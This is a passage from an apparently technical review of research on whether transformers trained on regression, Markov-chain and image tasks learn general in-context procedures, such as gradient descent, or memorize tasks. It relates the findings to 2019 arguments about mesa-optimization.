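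The mesa-optimizer that emerges can predict poorly. For long sequences that start from a normal distribution with variance σ², ab approaches κ₁/κ₂ = 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶) = 1/(5σ²). The prediction for each coordinate is then roughly the true value times xⱼ²/(5σ²), where xⱼ is that coordinate's starting value. Since xⱼ² averages σ², the prediction is on average a fifth of what it should be, and a longer context doesn't help. Each coordinate in each sequence needs its own step size, but the network learns only one, which must be small enough not to overshoot badly when a coordinate is large. If every sequence instead starts with a single non-zero coordinate of ±c, one step size of 1/c² works for all of them and the network predicts perfectly.

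Zheng and colleagues also examined a case that violates the condition, in which every sequence starts with a vector of ones. They proved that training doesn't lead to plain gradient descent in this case, because it moves some weights away from zero that must stay at zero for the algorithm to work. In simulations, the trained model appeared to run preconditioned gradient descent. The proof covers only this starting vector, and the condition is sufficient, so training on other distributions that violate it may still lead to a plain gradient step.

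*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), by Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, reports a similar result for transformers trained directly on regression problems. According to the summary of their theorem in *Context Collapse* (2026), the best one-layer network performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, and each additional layer can perform another. So the data may determine which optimization step a network learns more than whether it learns one, at least when the architecture gives the network few other ways to use its context.

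### Whether language models do the same

Language models learn from text, which is far messier than these sequences. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) accept that some transformer weights implement gradient descent, but argue that there is only weak evidence that ordinary language-model training produces such weights.

They criticize earlier experiments, including some by von Oswald, in which researchers trained transformers only on regression problems. Training a network only on lists of examples followed by a query directly encourages it to learn regression. The next-item experiments partly answer this objection because they used no labelled examples in training. But every training sequence came from a system that a network could predict by fitting a linear model, in some cases after transforming the observations, and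 this isn't guaranteed for ordinary text.

Shen and colleagues also compared the theoretical weights with those of LLaMA-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model. The construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, but LLaMA's matrices are much less sparse. This difference alone proves little, because a network can do the same calculation in different internal coordinates, where the matrices would have few zeros. A second objection is that the construction scales each step by the number of examples, and it is unclear how a language model would obtain this number.

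They also argue that gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas language models are sensitive to the order of their examples. They gave LLaMA eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders. Its outputs varied more across these orders than when they updated its parameters on the same examples using gradient descent, or variants that process examples one at a time. This sensitivity to order rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but it is weaker evidence against the multi-layer algorithms in the synthetic experiments, because causal masking can make those depend on order too.

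Finally, Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA's answers after reading up to eight examples with its answers after fine-tuning (further training that changes its parameters) on the same examples. On four classification tasks, the two methods favoured different words. In-context learning generally did better with few examples. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. This is good evidence against Dai and colleagues' proposal that in-context learning amounts to hidden fine-tuning of the language model. But von Oswald and colleagues place the fitted model in the activations, where fine-tuning can't reproduce it. Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the parts of the network that earlier work had pointed to, but acknowledge that they could not search all possible parts.

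Recognizing a familiar task may explain much of what language models do with examples. *Learning without training* (2025) cites an experiment in which randomizing the labels in the examples reduced performance only slightly. A network that fitted a model to those labels should have done much worse. Similarly, *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports Yin and Steinhardt's finding that larger language models learn from a few examples mainly through "function-vector heads", attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task. Induction heads matter less, although they may be a precursor during training.

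The algorithm a transformer learns might also depend on its size. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found in 2022 that small transformers behaved like gradient descent on regression problems and larger ones like exact least squares. Von Oswald's group interpreted the behaviour of larger models as gradient descent on transformed data. The two accounts can predict nearly the same outputs, because preconditioned gradient descent approaches the least-squares answer within a few steps.

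Later work has extended the optimization account to other synthetic problems, but hasn't settled whether it applies to language models. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify from examples by kernel gradient descent, which fits a function built from similarities between examples. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) argues that they use mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that can keep quantities such as probabilities within their allowed range. *Learning without training* still calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis, but notes that most tests on standard transformers have used lists of input-output pairs, unlike most prompts.

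### Whether fitting a regression is search

On the loose reading of "mesa-optimizer", the synthetic networks are clear examples because they run gradient descent, which is an optimizer. The single-layer case is unusually well understood.

The strict reading is harder to satisfy because these networks don't clearly represent an objective. The expression η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q) is a weighted sum that coincides with a gradient step on squared error, but it contains no loss function. A program that can differentiate any function it receives could switch to minimizing absolute error, whereas these networks would need different weights because the formula for squared error is built into the ones they have. If any formula that happens to maximize something counted as an optimizer, almost every program would qualify.

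The networks also hold one estimate at a time and correct it instead of comparing alternatives, which makes them more like Demski's guided missile than a chess program that scores candidate moves. A network with only one layer does a single calculation from a fixed starting point rather than a series of corrections. The estimate is about how the sequence works, and the networks have no actions to choose, so they don't compare the consequences of different choices.

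These experiments still weaken one argument against mesa-optimization, that gradient descent would never find an internal optimization algorithm because simpler heuristics would always be easier to learn. When the sequences were varied enough, training found a compact general procedure. This procedure took up most of the network, with early layers assembling the examples and later ones fitting a model to them. That supports the doubt in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* about whether researchers should expect to find a separate search module.

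A network would come closer to the strict reading if its input could switch the same circuit from minimizing squared error to some other quantity. The boundary still wouldn't be sharp, because it is unclear how much a circuit can change before it becomes a different circuit with a different formula built in.

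## Regression: how many training tasks it takes

The transformers that learned to run gradient descent were trained on a new task in every sequence, so they had no set of answers to store. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made storing answers possible by training transformers on a fixed set of regression problems. They varied the size of the set up to about a million and looked for the size at which the networks began to solve problems outside the set.

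### A fixed set of tasks

Each task is a weight vector w of eight numbers. Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew M of these vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept them for the whole run. For each training sequence they picked one of the M vectors at random, drew 16 new inputs x (also vectors of eight numbers), and calculated

y = w·x + noise

with a noise variance of σ² = 0.25. The network had to predict each y from the current x and the pairs before it. Because the inputs and the noise were always new, no sequence ever came up twice, and the only thing worth memorizing was the set of M vectors.

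Their main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences in its standard run. With 16,384 tasks, that is almost 8,000 sequences per task. After training, they tested each network on new sequences from the M training tasks and on sequences from newly drawn weight vectors.

### Two ways to predict

A network that has memorized the M vectors can check how well each one fits the examples so far and average them accordingly. Its estimate of w is then

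w_mem = Σ pᵢw⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where w⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th memorized vector and the weights pᵢ add up to one. In Bayesian terms this is a posterior average. It starts from the assumption that all M vectors are equally likely and updates their probabilities after each example.

Ridge regression needs no memorized vectors:

w_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the list of their outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with an extra term, σ²I, which pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples. No estimator does better on average if w can be any vector from the normal distribution.

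Suppose a one-dimensional training set contains only the tasks w = 2 and w = −1, and the first example is x = 1, y = 1.5. The memorizing solution puts nearly all its weight on w = 2, because with this much noise an error of 0.5 is far more likely than an error of 2.5. Ridge regression estimates w as 1.5/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2. If the sequence comes from w = 2, the memorizing solution is already correct after one example, while the ridge estimate is 0.8 too low. If it comes from a new task with w = 1.4, ridge regression is closer and tends to improve with every further example, while the memorizing solution stays at 2.

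The memorizing solution has a lower training loss than ridge regression. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of y given everything known, and during training that includes the fact that w is one of M particular vectors. Ridge regression doesn't use this fact. The gap in loss shrinks as M grows and the vectors fill the space, but it stays above zero while M is finite. If a network trained on a finite set of tasks ends up doing ridge regression, something other than the training loss must explain why.

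### Where the threshold lies

With up to about 64 training tasks, the main network predicted almost exactly as well as the memorizing solution on those tasks, but did badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to beat the memorizing solution on new tasks, and its predictions gradually moved towards those of ridge regression.

This might only mean that the network had not been trained enough to memorize a longer list of tasks. Raventós and colleagues therefore increased the number of sequences per task without adding any tasks, which ought to encourage memorization. With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, it did, and the networks' predictions moved away from ridge regression. But with 2¹⁵ or more tasks, the same increase moved them closer to ridge regression. The threshold therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold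 as doubling the number of sequences per step.

A smaller network, with four layers and half the width, had its threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² (2,048 and 4,096) tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained it for up to two million steps to see whether the effect would go away. Below the threshold, the network first approached ridge regression, then drifted back towards the memorizing solution. The number of steps before it turned back grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks about doubled the time. Above the threshold, the network did not turn back within the two million steps, and its learning curves looked much like those of a network that received a new task in every sequence.

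Imperfect memory is another possible explanation. A network that stored the training vectors imprecisely would treat nearby vectors as possible too, and would do better on new tasks for that reason alone. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each memorized vector with a cloud of vectors around it and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. With 8,192 or more training tasks, the main network still did better than this blurred version of the memorizing solution. They also tested the network on tasks halfway between pairs of training vectors. It did no better on these than the memorizing solution when trained on 32 tasks, but did as well as ridge regression when trained on 32,768.

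All of this evidence is behavioural. It shows that the network's outputs match those of ridge regression, but the network might compute them by gradient descent, as in von Oswald's experiments, or by some other method.

### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with weight vectors of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, using a 12-layer network, and found thresholds of roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ training tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, although three points spaced by doublings can't establish an exact law. A network that relied on stored examples to cover the space of possible tasks would need far more, since dividing each dimension into only four intervals gives 65,536 cells in eight dimensions and over four billion in sixteen. With about a million training tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested,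 while the memorizing solution fell further behind as the dimension grew.

Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step, lowered the threshold. This agrees with the 2019 claim that pressure towards simplicity favours runtime computation, if smaller parameters mean a simpler solution. That link is loose, because weight decay penalizes the size of the parameters, not the length of the solution's description. Past the threshold, networks with more weight decay also ended up further from ridge regression, so their general solution was less accurate.

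Adding depth or width raised the threshold in the small network, but adding width made no difference in the main one. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the small network lacked capacity and the main one did not. Every network was a transformer, so both results concern the number of parameters or layers rather than the type of network. They fit the argument of Hubinger and colleagues that having few parameters pushes a model towards a compact policy, although image-classification experiments have found the opposite effect of model size.

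### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the threshold as a trade-off between loss and description length. The memorizing solution has the lower loss, but its description contains every task and so gets longer as M grows, while the description of ridge regression, the general solution, stays the same length. If training is biased towards solutions with short descriptions, it should produce ridge regression first and switch to the memorizing solution only when the evidence for that solution outweighs its longer description.

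They treat training as a Bayesian comparison of the two solutions. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the amount by which the general solution's loss on the training tasks exceeds the memorizing solution's. K_mem and K_gen are the description lengths of the two solutions in bits. The first term measures the evidence from the data. It grows more slowly than N because networks learn less from each additional batch as training goes on, and α controls how much less. The second term is the simplicity bias, which comes from assuming that a solution of length K has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). The network's predictions should then be a mixture of the two solutions' predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing solution.

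To see what the formula predicts, suppose α = β = 0.5 and γ = 1, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than fitted. Suppose also that the general solution takes 4,096 bits and that each memorized task adds 256 bits, enough for eight 32-bit numbers. Finally, suppose the loss advantage of memorizing shrinks from 0.2 with 64 tasks to 0.05 with 1,024, because a longer list more closely resembles the full range of tasks.

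| | 64 tasks | 1,024 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Description length of the memorizing solution | 20,480 bits | 266,240 bits |
| Simplicity term | 54.8 | 313.3 |
| η after 10,000 steps | −34.8 | −308.3 |
| η after 100,000 steps | 8.4 | −297.5 |
| Steps until η = 0 | about 75,000 | about 39 million |

With 64 tasks, the network does ridge regression after 10,000 steps and has switched to the memorizing solution by 100,000. With 1,024 tasks, it would take about 520 times as long to switch. The memorizing solution's longer description accounts for a factor of about 33, and its smaller loss advantage for a further factor of 16. Someone who stopped both runs at 100,000 steps would conclude there was a threshold between 64 and 1,024 tasks.

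The 64-task network in this example shows transient generalization, in which a network becomes able to solve new tasks early in training and then gradually loses that ability. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this at moderate numbers of tasks in three settings: regression, classifying items from labelled examples, and predicting the colour of balls drawn from an urn. In the urn setting, the time to the changeover grew faster than the number of tasks, as the formula predicts. With 512 urns, they trained for up to ten million steps to look for the changeover.

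The formula also fits the networks' behaviour closely. For each configuration, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of training length and number of tasks, then used the formula to predict the rest. In the main comparisons, the predicted share of memorizing correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' measured position between the two solutions. Wider networks had a smaller fitted β, which means a weaker penalty on complexity and more memorizing. This agrees with what Raventós and colleagues found for their small network.

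The description lengths deserve less confidence. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each solution in Python, compressed the code together with any stored data, and used the smallest file that any of four compression programs produced. A program that is short in Python may be hard for a transformer to implement, and a long one may be easy. In three of the classification configurations, the estimate failed to explain why networks memorized a small number of items, and the researchers multiplied the size of the general program by five to get a good fit. The weight vectors also came from a random number generator, so a very short program could in principle reproduce the whole list, but neither a file compressor nor, presumably, a transformer could discover it. The theory's measure of complexity must therefore be relative to what training can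 find.

If this account is broadly right, varied tasks and simplicity bias overlap as conditions, although Hubinger and colleagues listed them separately in 2019. In their formula, variety matters because training has to be divided among the task instances. In this account, it matters because the network would have to store a longer list of answers, and that length matters only if there is a simplicity bias. The formulas also differ on longer training, which cancels out of the 2019 comparison but here favours stored answers for as long as they have the lower loss.

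### Whether the general solution lasts

This last point leads Wurgaft and colleagues to dispute the 2023 conclusion of Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 and 512 regression tasks and found that the networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing solution at once, but faster towards the memorizing one. They think such networks would probably begin to move away from ridge regression after very long training.

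Their experiment doesn't settle this. They regard 256 tasks as above the threshold because the networks still solved new tasks after 100,000 steps. Raventós and colleagues instead define the threshold by the effect of additional data, and even their small network reached it only at 2,048 tasks or more. The networks trained on 256 tasks may therefore be in the range where everyone expects the general solution to fade eventually. The formula also failed to predict that some networks, when trained with a constant learning rate, would stop partway towards the memorizing solution and stay there. Gradually reducing the learning rate helped them go further, but in regression this worked after a warm-up of 500 steps and failed after one of 5,000.

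*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views, based on the circuits inside the networks. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. To find out which parts of a network affected its output, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the output changed.

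The general solution is an induction head, which here finds earlier occurrences of the current state. The memorizing solution uses a different circuit, which summarizes the whole sequence to identify the chain it came from, then retrieves that chain's stored probabilities. This evidence comes from interventions, although it concerns Markov chains, not regression.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds instead of one. The first depends on which circuit forms sooner. Above it, the induction head takes the same time to appear however many chains there are, and the network generalizes before it can memorize. The second depends on how many chains the memorizing circuit can represent. Between the two, generalization is transient, and it lasts longer the closer K is to the second threshold K₂\*, in proportion to about

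1/(K₂\* − K)²

Halving the distance to K₂\* therefore makes the general phase last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that above K₂\* the network never goes back to memorizing, because it can't reliably store and retrieve any of the chains. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no such capacity limit, so under it the network always switches to memorizing eventually, unless the loss advantage of memorizing vanishes.

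Simpler models show part of the same pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are 10 training tasks and falls steadily when there are 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner whose internal features stay fixed with one that adapts them. More varied training improved both on unseen tasks, but it made the fixed-feature learner less accurate on its training tasks. For the adaptive learner, the main effect was the improvement on unseen tasks.

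The timing in these results matters for the reachability condition. Training can settle on a general circuit because it forms first, even if another solution has a lower loss. Variety may also speed up learning. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reproduces a finding by Kim and colleagues that training on a mixture of linear, quadratic and other regression problems shortens the initial plateau, the period in which the loss hardly falls. A transformer trained on the mixture learned much faster than transformers trained on each type alone.

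### How far apart the tasks lie

Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. A network might learn much less from a large number of very similar tasks, so in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how widely the tasks were spread.

They used weight vectors of length one in ten dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere, and took training tasks only from a cap around one pole. The angle φ from the pole to the edge of the cap measures the spread, so a cap of 180° covers the whole sphere. They trained networks at every multiple of 15° and tested them on tasks from all over the sphere. Up to about 120°, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks opposite the centre of the cap. Adding noise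 to the examples moved the transition to about 135°.

The best Bayesian estimator for the training tasks could not do this. Its prior covers only vectors inside the cap, so its best possible estimate for a task outside the cap is the nearest point on the edge. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more already did better than that on the most distant tasks. With few examples, though, the narrowly trained networks predicted tasks inside their cap more accurately than ordinary least squares did.

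In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the networks had to generalize to only the remaining 6%. In three dimensions the same cap leaves out a quarter of the surface, and Goddard and colleagues still found the transition near 120°. The angle between the new tasks and the familiar ones therefore seems to matter more than the share of tasks missing from training. Using two, three or ten layers didn't move the transition either, whereas depth did affect how many tasks Raventós and colleagues' small network needed.

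To study the number and spread of tasks together, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 tasks each, varying the size of the cap the tasks came from. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside their cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap solved new tasks inside it but failed outside. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded everywhere. The boundaries between these outcomes ran diagonally, so the number of tasks needed depended on how widely they were spread. A few tasks spread over a large cap have wide gaps between them, so extra spread can do harm.

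These results lend some support to the worry that N in the 2019 formula has no unique value. An environment can be varied because it contains many situations or because its situations differ greatly, and these two kinds of variety have different effects on what the network learns. Even training on widely differing tasks doesn't guarantee success on every kind of new task. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on linear tasks whose weight vectors were at right angles to all those in training. They also point out that it is unclear how to measure the similarity of two tasks outside linear problems.

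### A general procedure without planning

The regression experiments are the most direct test so far of the claim that varied tasks favour runtime computation over stored answers. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks while keeping the network and the amount of training the same. With enough tasks, the network used a general procedure, even though stored answers would have given a lower training loss. They describe in-context learning as potentially harmful because no engineer builds in the learning algorithm, and they cite Hubinger and colleagues on this point.

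Crossing the threshold is clearly not the same as starting to search. Like the networks that ran gradient descent, a network above the threshold is probably a mesa-optimizer only on the loose reading. The formula for the memorizing solution comes closer to the strict definition, because it scores each of M candidate vectors by its squared error. But a network whose outputs match that formula doesn't have to compute them this way, and the memorizing circuit for Markov chains works from a summary of the sequence.

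Neither solution involves planning, because regression gives the network no actions to choose. Regression also makes a general procedure unusually easy to learn, because the procedure is short to describe and takes little computation to run. A search over plans may be just as short to describe but take many more steps each time, possibly more than a transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform. More varied tasks would still increase the capacity needed to store plans, but training might then produce better heuristics instead of search.

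It is also unclear how the threshold would apply to language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks or count them. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* describes the evidence on unfamiliar tasks as mixed. It cites many studies of linear regression that report success, and a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found in-context learning generally works only on language data similar to the training data.

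## Image classification: model size, memory and getting stuck

Linear regression takes so little computation that even small transformers can carry out a general procedure for it. Learning to classify images from examples is harder. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues trained networks to do this in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), varying the number of tasks and the size and type of network.

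### Millions of tasks from one set of digits

MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with labels from 0 to 9. To turn this one task into many, Kirsch and colleagues scrambled it. For each new task they drew a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels, and changed every image x (a list of pixel values) and its label y as follows:

x → Ax,  y → ρ(y)

Multiplying by A mixes all the pixels, so a person would see only noise, but two images of the same digit still resemble each other more than images of different digits do. The scrambled threes might be labeled 7 in one task and 0 in another. Some training runs used 2²⁵ tasks, about 33.6 million.

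The transformer received a sequence of 100 images from one task. Each image came with the correct label of the previous image, and the transformer had to predict the current image's label. On a new task, it could only guess at first, with a 10% chance of being right, because it had not yet seen how the task assigned labels. By the last image, it had seen 99 labelled examples.

For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained an ordinary network that received a single scrambled image and no examples. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, which agrees with earlier evidence that networks store a roughly constant number of bits per parameter. It never solved new tasks, because a single image contains no information about how a new task assigns labels.

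A transformer could get past this limit. Once it was large enough and had at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks, it could fit a seemingly unlimited number of tasks and also solved new ones. The comparison shows the advantage of learning at runtime, since the storage a network needs stops growing with the number of tasks. It doesn't show that attention is needed, because it changes both the architecture and the input.

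### From memorizing to learning

Kirsch and colleagues compared the transformer's accuracy on the first and last images of a sequence and found three phases as the number of training tasks increased. With few tasks, the transformer memorized them all and did as well on the first image as on the last. With more tasks, its accuracy rose over the sequence, but only on tasks from training, so it was using the examples to identify which training task the sequence came from. With many tasks, its accuracy also rose on new tasks.

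In the regression experiments, a network could not rely purely on memorizing from the first input. The inputs looked the same in every task, so even a network that had memorized all the tasks needed examples to tell them apart. In the image experiments, a network can identify the task from how the input is scrambled.

In the last phase, a transformer trained on scrambled digits could also classify scrambled images of clothing from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST, just as well as a transformer trained on the clothing. Transfer from clothing to digits also worked, though less well.

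The change from memorizing to general learning was abrupt on MNIST. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer from 32 random starting points for each number of tasks. With around 6,000 tasks, some runs memorized and others learned to solve new tasks, with almost none in between. The change was smoother on Fashion-MNIST.

This evidence is behavioural, since Kirsch and colleagues didn't trace the procedure inside the network. The network's accuracy on MNIST was close to that of a simple classifier trained by gradient descent on the same 99 examples, but two different algorithms could easily reach similar accuracy.

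Precomputation, in the form of stored knowledge about images in general, also made learning at runtime much more efficient. From raw pixels, the transformer reached only 19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network already trained to recognize photographs, it reached about 45% after 100 examples.

### Memory against parameters

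A system that learns while it runs has to keep what it has learned somewhere. Kirsch and colleagues call this its state and define it as the information bottleneck through which a sequence must pass before the network makes a prediction. They compared the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads one example at a time and updates a vector of fixed size. Everything the LSTM learns from the examples has to fit into that vector. A transformer instead keeps a record of every earlier position in every layer, so the size of its state grows roughly as

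key size × number of layers × sequence length

Kirsch and colleagues' default transformer had keys of 32 numbers, four layers and sequences of 100 images. Multiplying these gives a memory of 12,800 numbers, without counting its eight attention heads separately. The LSTM's hidden vector had 256. These counts ignore constant factors, but the gap is large enough that they don't matter much.

The table shows accuracy on the hundredth image after training on scrambled MNIST. The last row shows the accuracy of the classifier trained by gradient descent on the 99 examples.

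| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Random images and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.70% | 62.24% | 100.00% |
| LSTM | 25.39% | 28.12% | 58.72% |
| Gradient descent on the examples | 70.31% | 50.78% | 100.00% |

Each task in the random column has only ten images, with arbitrary labels, so a sequence of 100 repeats them many times and a network only needs to remember ten image-label pairs. The LSTM often failed at this too, which suggests that it had trouble storing the examples as well as drawing conclusions from them. But Kirsch and colleagues also found that LSTMs with larger vectors were harder to train, so memory alone may not explain its low scores.

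Kirsch and colleagues got better evidence by varying the state size in several architectures. Architectures with the same state size performed about equally well, even when their numbers of parameters were very different, and state size predicted performance better than the number of parameters did. The two can grow at different rates. An LSTM with n hidden units has about 4n² recurrent weights but carries only about 2n numbers from one step to the next. They also built a version that stores a matrix, so that its memory grows with n² instead.

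This supports the 2019 claim that state favours runtime optimization, though for a somewhat different reason. The 2019 argument was mainly that a network with memory can save intermediate results and so carry out longer computations. In the image tasks, memory holds the examples or what the network has extracted from them, which any learner needs, however little it computes. The finding that the Sokoban network improves with extra time is closer to the original argument. The comparison across architectures also shows only a correlation, since the settings that enlarge a network's state change its computation too.

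### Slopes, barriers and plateaus

A network may have enough memory and parameters for a general procedure and still not learn it. An algorithm is reachable if the loss falls along most of some path from the starting parameters to that algorithm, since training can get past small increases in the loss.

Training can fail to find a good algorithm because every path to it passes through parameter settings with a much higher loss. The 2019 concern about half-built search procedures is about this kind of barrier. Even without a barrier, the loss may change so little along the path that training ends before reaching the algorithm. In a clear case from Kirsch and colleagues, the loss on 65,536 tasks made from Fashion-MNIST hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Someone who stopped training after 30,000 steps might have concluded that the network couldn't learn the tasks.

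During this plateau, the network memorized small biases in the training data, and its loss on new tasks rose. The gradients were tiny in every layer except the last. Adam, the variant of gradient descent used here, normally compensates for small gradients by rescaling them:

update = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradients are around 10⁻¹⁰ and ε is 10⁻⁸, for example, ε dominates the denominator and the parameters move at about 1% of the usual speed. Kirsch and colleagues more than halved the length of the plateau by making ε smaller.

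Larger batches also shortened the plateau in training steps, though the network had to process more tasks in total before leaving it. Training averages the gradient over a batch of sequences before each parameter update, so a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient.

More training tasks made the plateau longer. After 50,000 steps, some networks had memorized their tasks and others were still stuck. Only networks trained with large enough batches, and on enough tasks but not too many, had learned to solve new ones. More task variety therefore made runtime learning more useful but also harder to achieve. The 2019 formula leaves out this added difficulty because it assumes that f(x), the optimization needed to build a searcher, doesn't depend on the number of instances N. In these experiments, the number of training steps needed, which is roughly equivalent to f(x), increased with the number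 of tasks.

Kirsch and colleagues suspect that memorizing a little at the start helps the network progress, and that a large number of tasks prevents this. To test this, they used the same assignment of labels for a fraction of every batch, and the plateau disappeared. The network first memorized the repeated assignment and then learned to solve new tasks, even when the repeated assignment made up most of the training data. The runs with 33.6 million tasks used the repeated assignment for 90% of the data, so their data was less varied than the number of tasks suggests.

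It is still unclear why memorizing sometimes leads to general learning. Networks that memorized because they were trained on too few tasks didn't later learn to solve new ones, even when Kirsch and colleagues applied strong weight decay. They think ordinary data, including language, may contain many easy sub-tasks that work like the repeated assignment, but they didn't test this.

### When more variety shortens the wait

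Other experiments seem to contradict the finding that more tasks lengthen the plateau. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers on up to six kinds of problem at once. On linear regression alone, the plateau lasted 35,600 steps on average, but with all six kinds it lasted 1,900. Since each kind supplied a sixth of the data, the network needed less than 1% as many linear regression sequences to leave the plateau.

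The effect was even larger for a problem called sparse parity. Each input consists of ten numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them. The network has to work out from the examples which two. Only 45 pairs are possible, yet a transformer trained on this problem alone was still stuck after a million steps. When the training mixture also included the other five kinds of problem, the transformer left the plateau after 2,300 steps.

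Sparse parity is a good example of poor reachability because knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't help predict their product. There are only 45 tasks, so the number of tasks isn't the obstacle.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Kirsch and colleagues added more tasks of the same kind, which left less for the network to memorize. Kim and colleagues added different kinds of task, which probably share some component that is easier to learn from several kinds at once. They found support for this when they took networks that had just left the plateau on one kind of task and trained them on another. The second plateau was shorter, so the networks had already learned something useful for both.

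It isn't known what they had learned. It doesn't seem to be just an induction head, because first training a network on a retrieval task that an induction head can solve didn't shorten the later plateaus much. Kim and colleagues describe the benefit of mixing tasks as a tendency, not a law. When they added a task based on randomly generated automata, it helped the other tasks, but its own plateau got no shorter.

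### How half a mechanism can start to form

Gibson and colleagues studied a plateau and explained how training leaves it. Their networks learned to predict Markov chains using an induction head, which needs two parts. In the first layer, each position stores the item just before it. In the second layer, the current position attends to positions whose stored item matches the current item, because the items at those positions show what followed it earlier. The strengths of these two parts are δ and β, respectively.

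If neither part were any use without the other, training couldn't get started from a point where both strengths were zero, which is the trap that Zheng and colleagues avoided by assuming non-zero starting values. But Gibson and colleagues calculated that each part has a small benefit of its own:

L ≈ L₀ − c_β β − c_δ δ

L₀ is the loss on the plateau, and c_β and c_δ are small positive numbers that depend on the data. For example, the next item is slightly more likely than average to repeat the item two places before it, so attending to the previous item lowers the loss slightly. Both strengths therefore grow slowly until the parts begin to reinforce each other, and then the loss drops suddenly.

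To check this, they removed the regularity by redrawing the second-to-last item in each sequence. As the calculation predicted, δ in a simplified transformer then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly. The calculation also predicts that the plateau lengthens roughly as N/log N, where N is the sequence length. This matched their simulations with a basic form of gradient descent, but not those with more elaborate optimizers.

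This weakens the argument that training can't build a mechanism whose parts are useful only in combination, because a slight benefit from each part can be enough. But Gibson and colleagues call it fortuitous that the biases in their data point towards the induction head, and there might be no similar biases towards a procedure for comparing plans.

### Running a procedure and storing the answers

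In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, only the larger transformers learned to solve new image tasks, whereas in regression, a larger network could need more tasks before it stopped memorizing. These results appear to conflict, but they probably differ because networks use capacity both to run a general procedure and to store individual tasks.

Suppose, for illustration, that the general procedure takes 100,000 parameters and each memorized task takes 50. Memorizing 8,192 tasks then takes 409,600 parameters. A network with 50,000 parameters can't do either. One with 200,000 can run the general procedure but can't store every task. One with a million can do both, and which solution it learns depends on their losses, simplicity bias and which is quicker to learn. Someone comparing the two smaller networks would conclude that size favours runtime learning, while someone comparing the two larger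 ones might conclude the opposite. With 65,536 tasks, memorizing takes about 3.3 million parameters, so general learning has the advantage over a much wider range of sizes.

Both of the 2019 arguments about capacity can then be right. A model needs enough capacity to represent an optimizer, but once it has that, a tight limit on its size favours compact solutions over stored ones. The regression networks were probably large enough to run the general procedure, but the smallest image networks were not.

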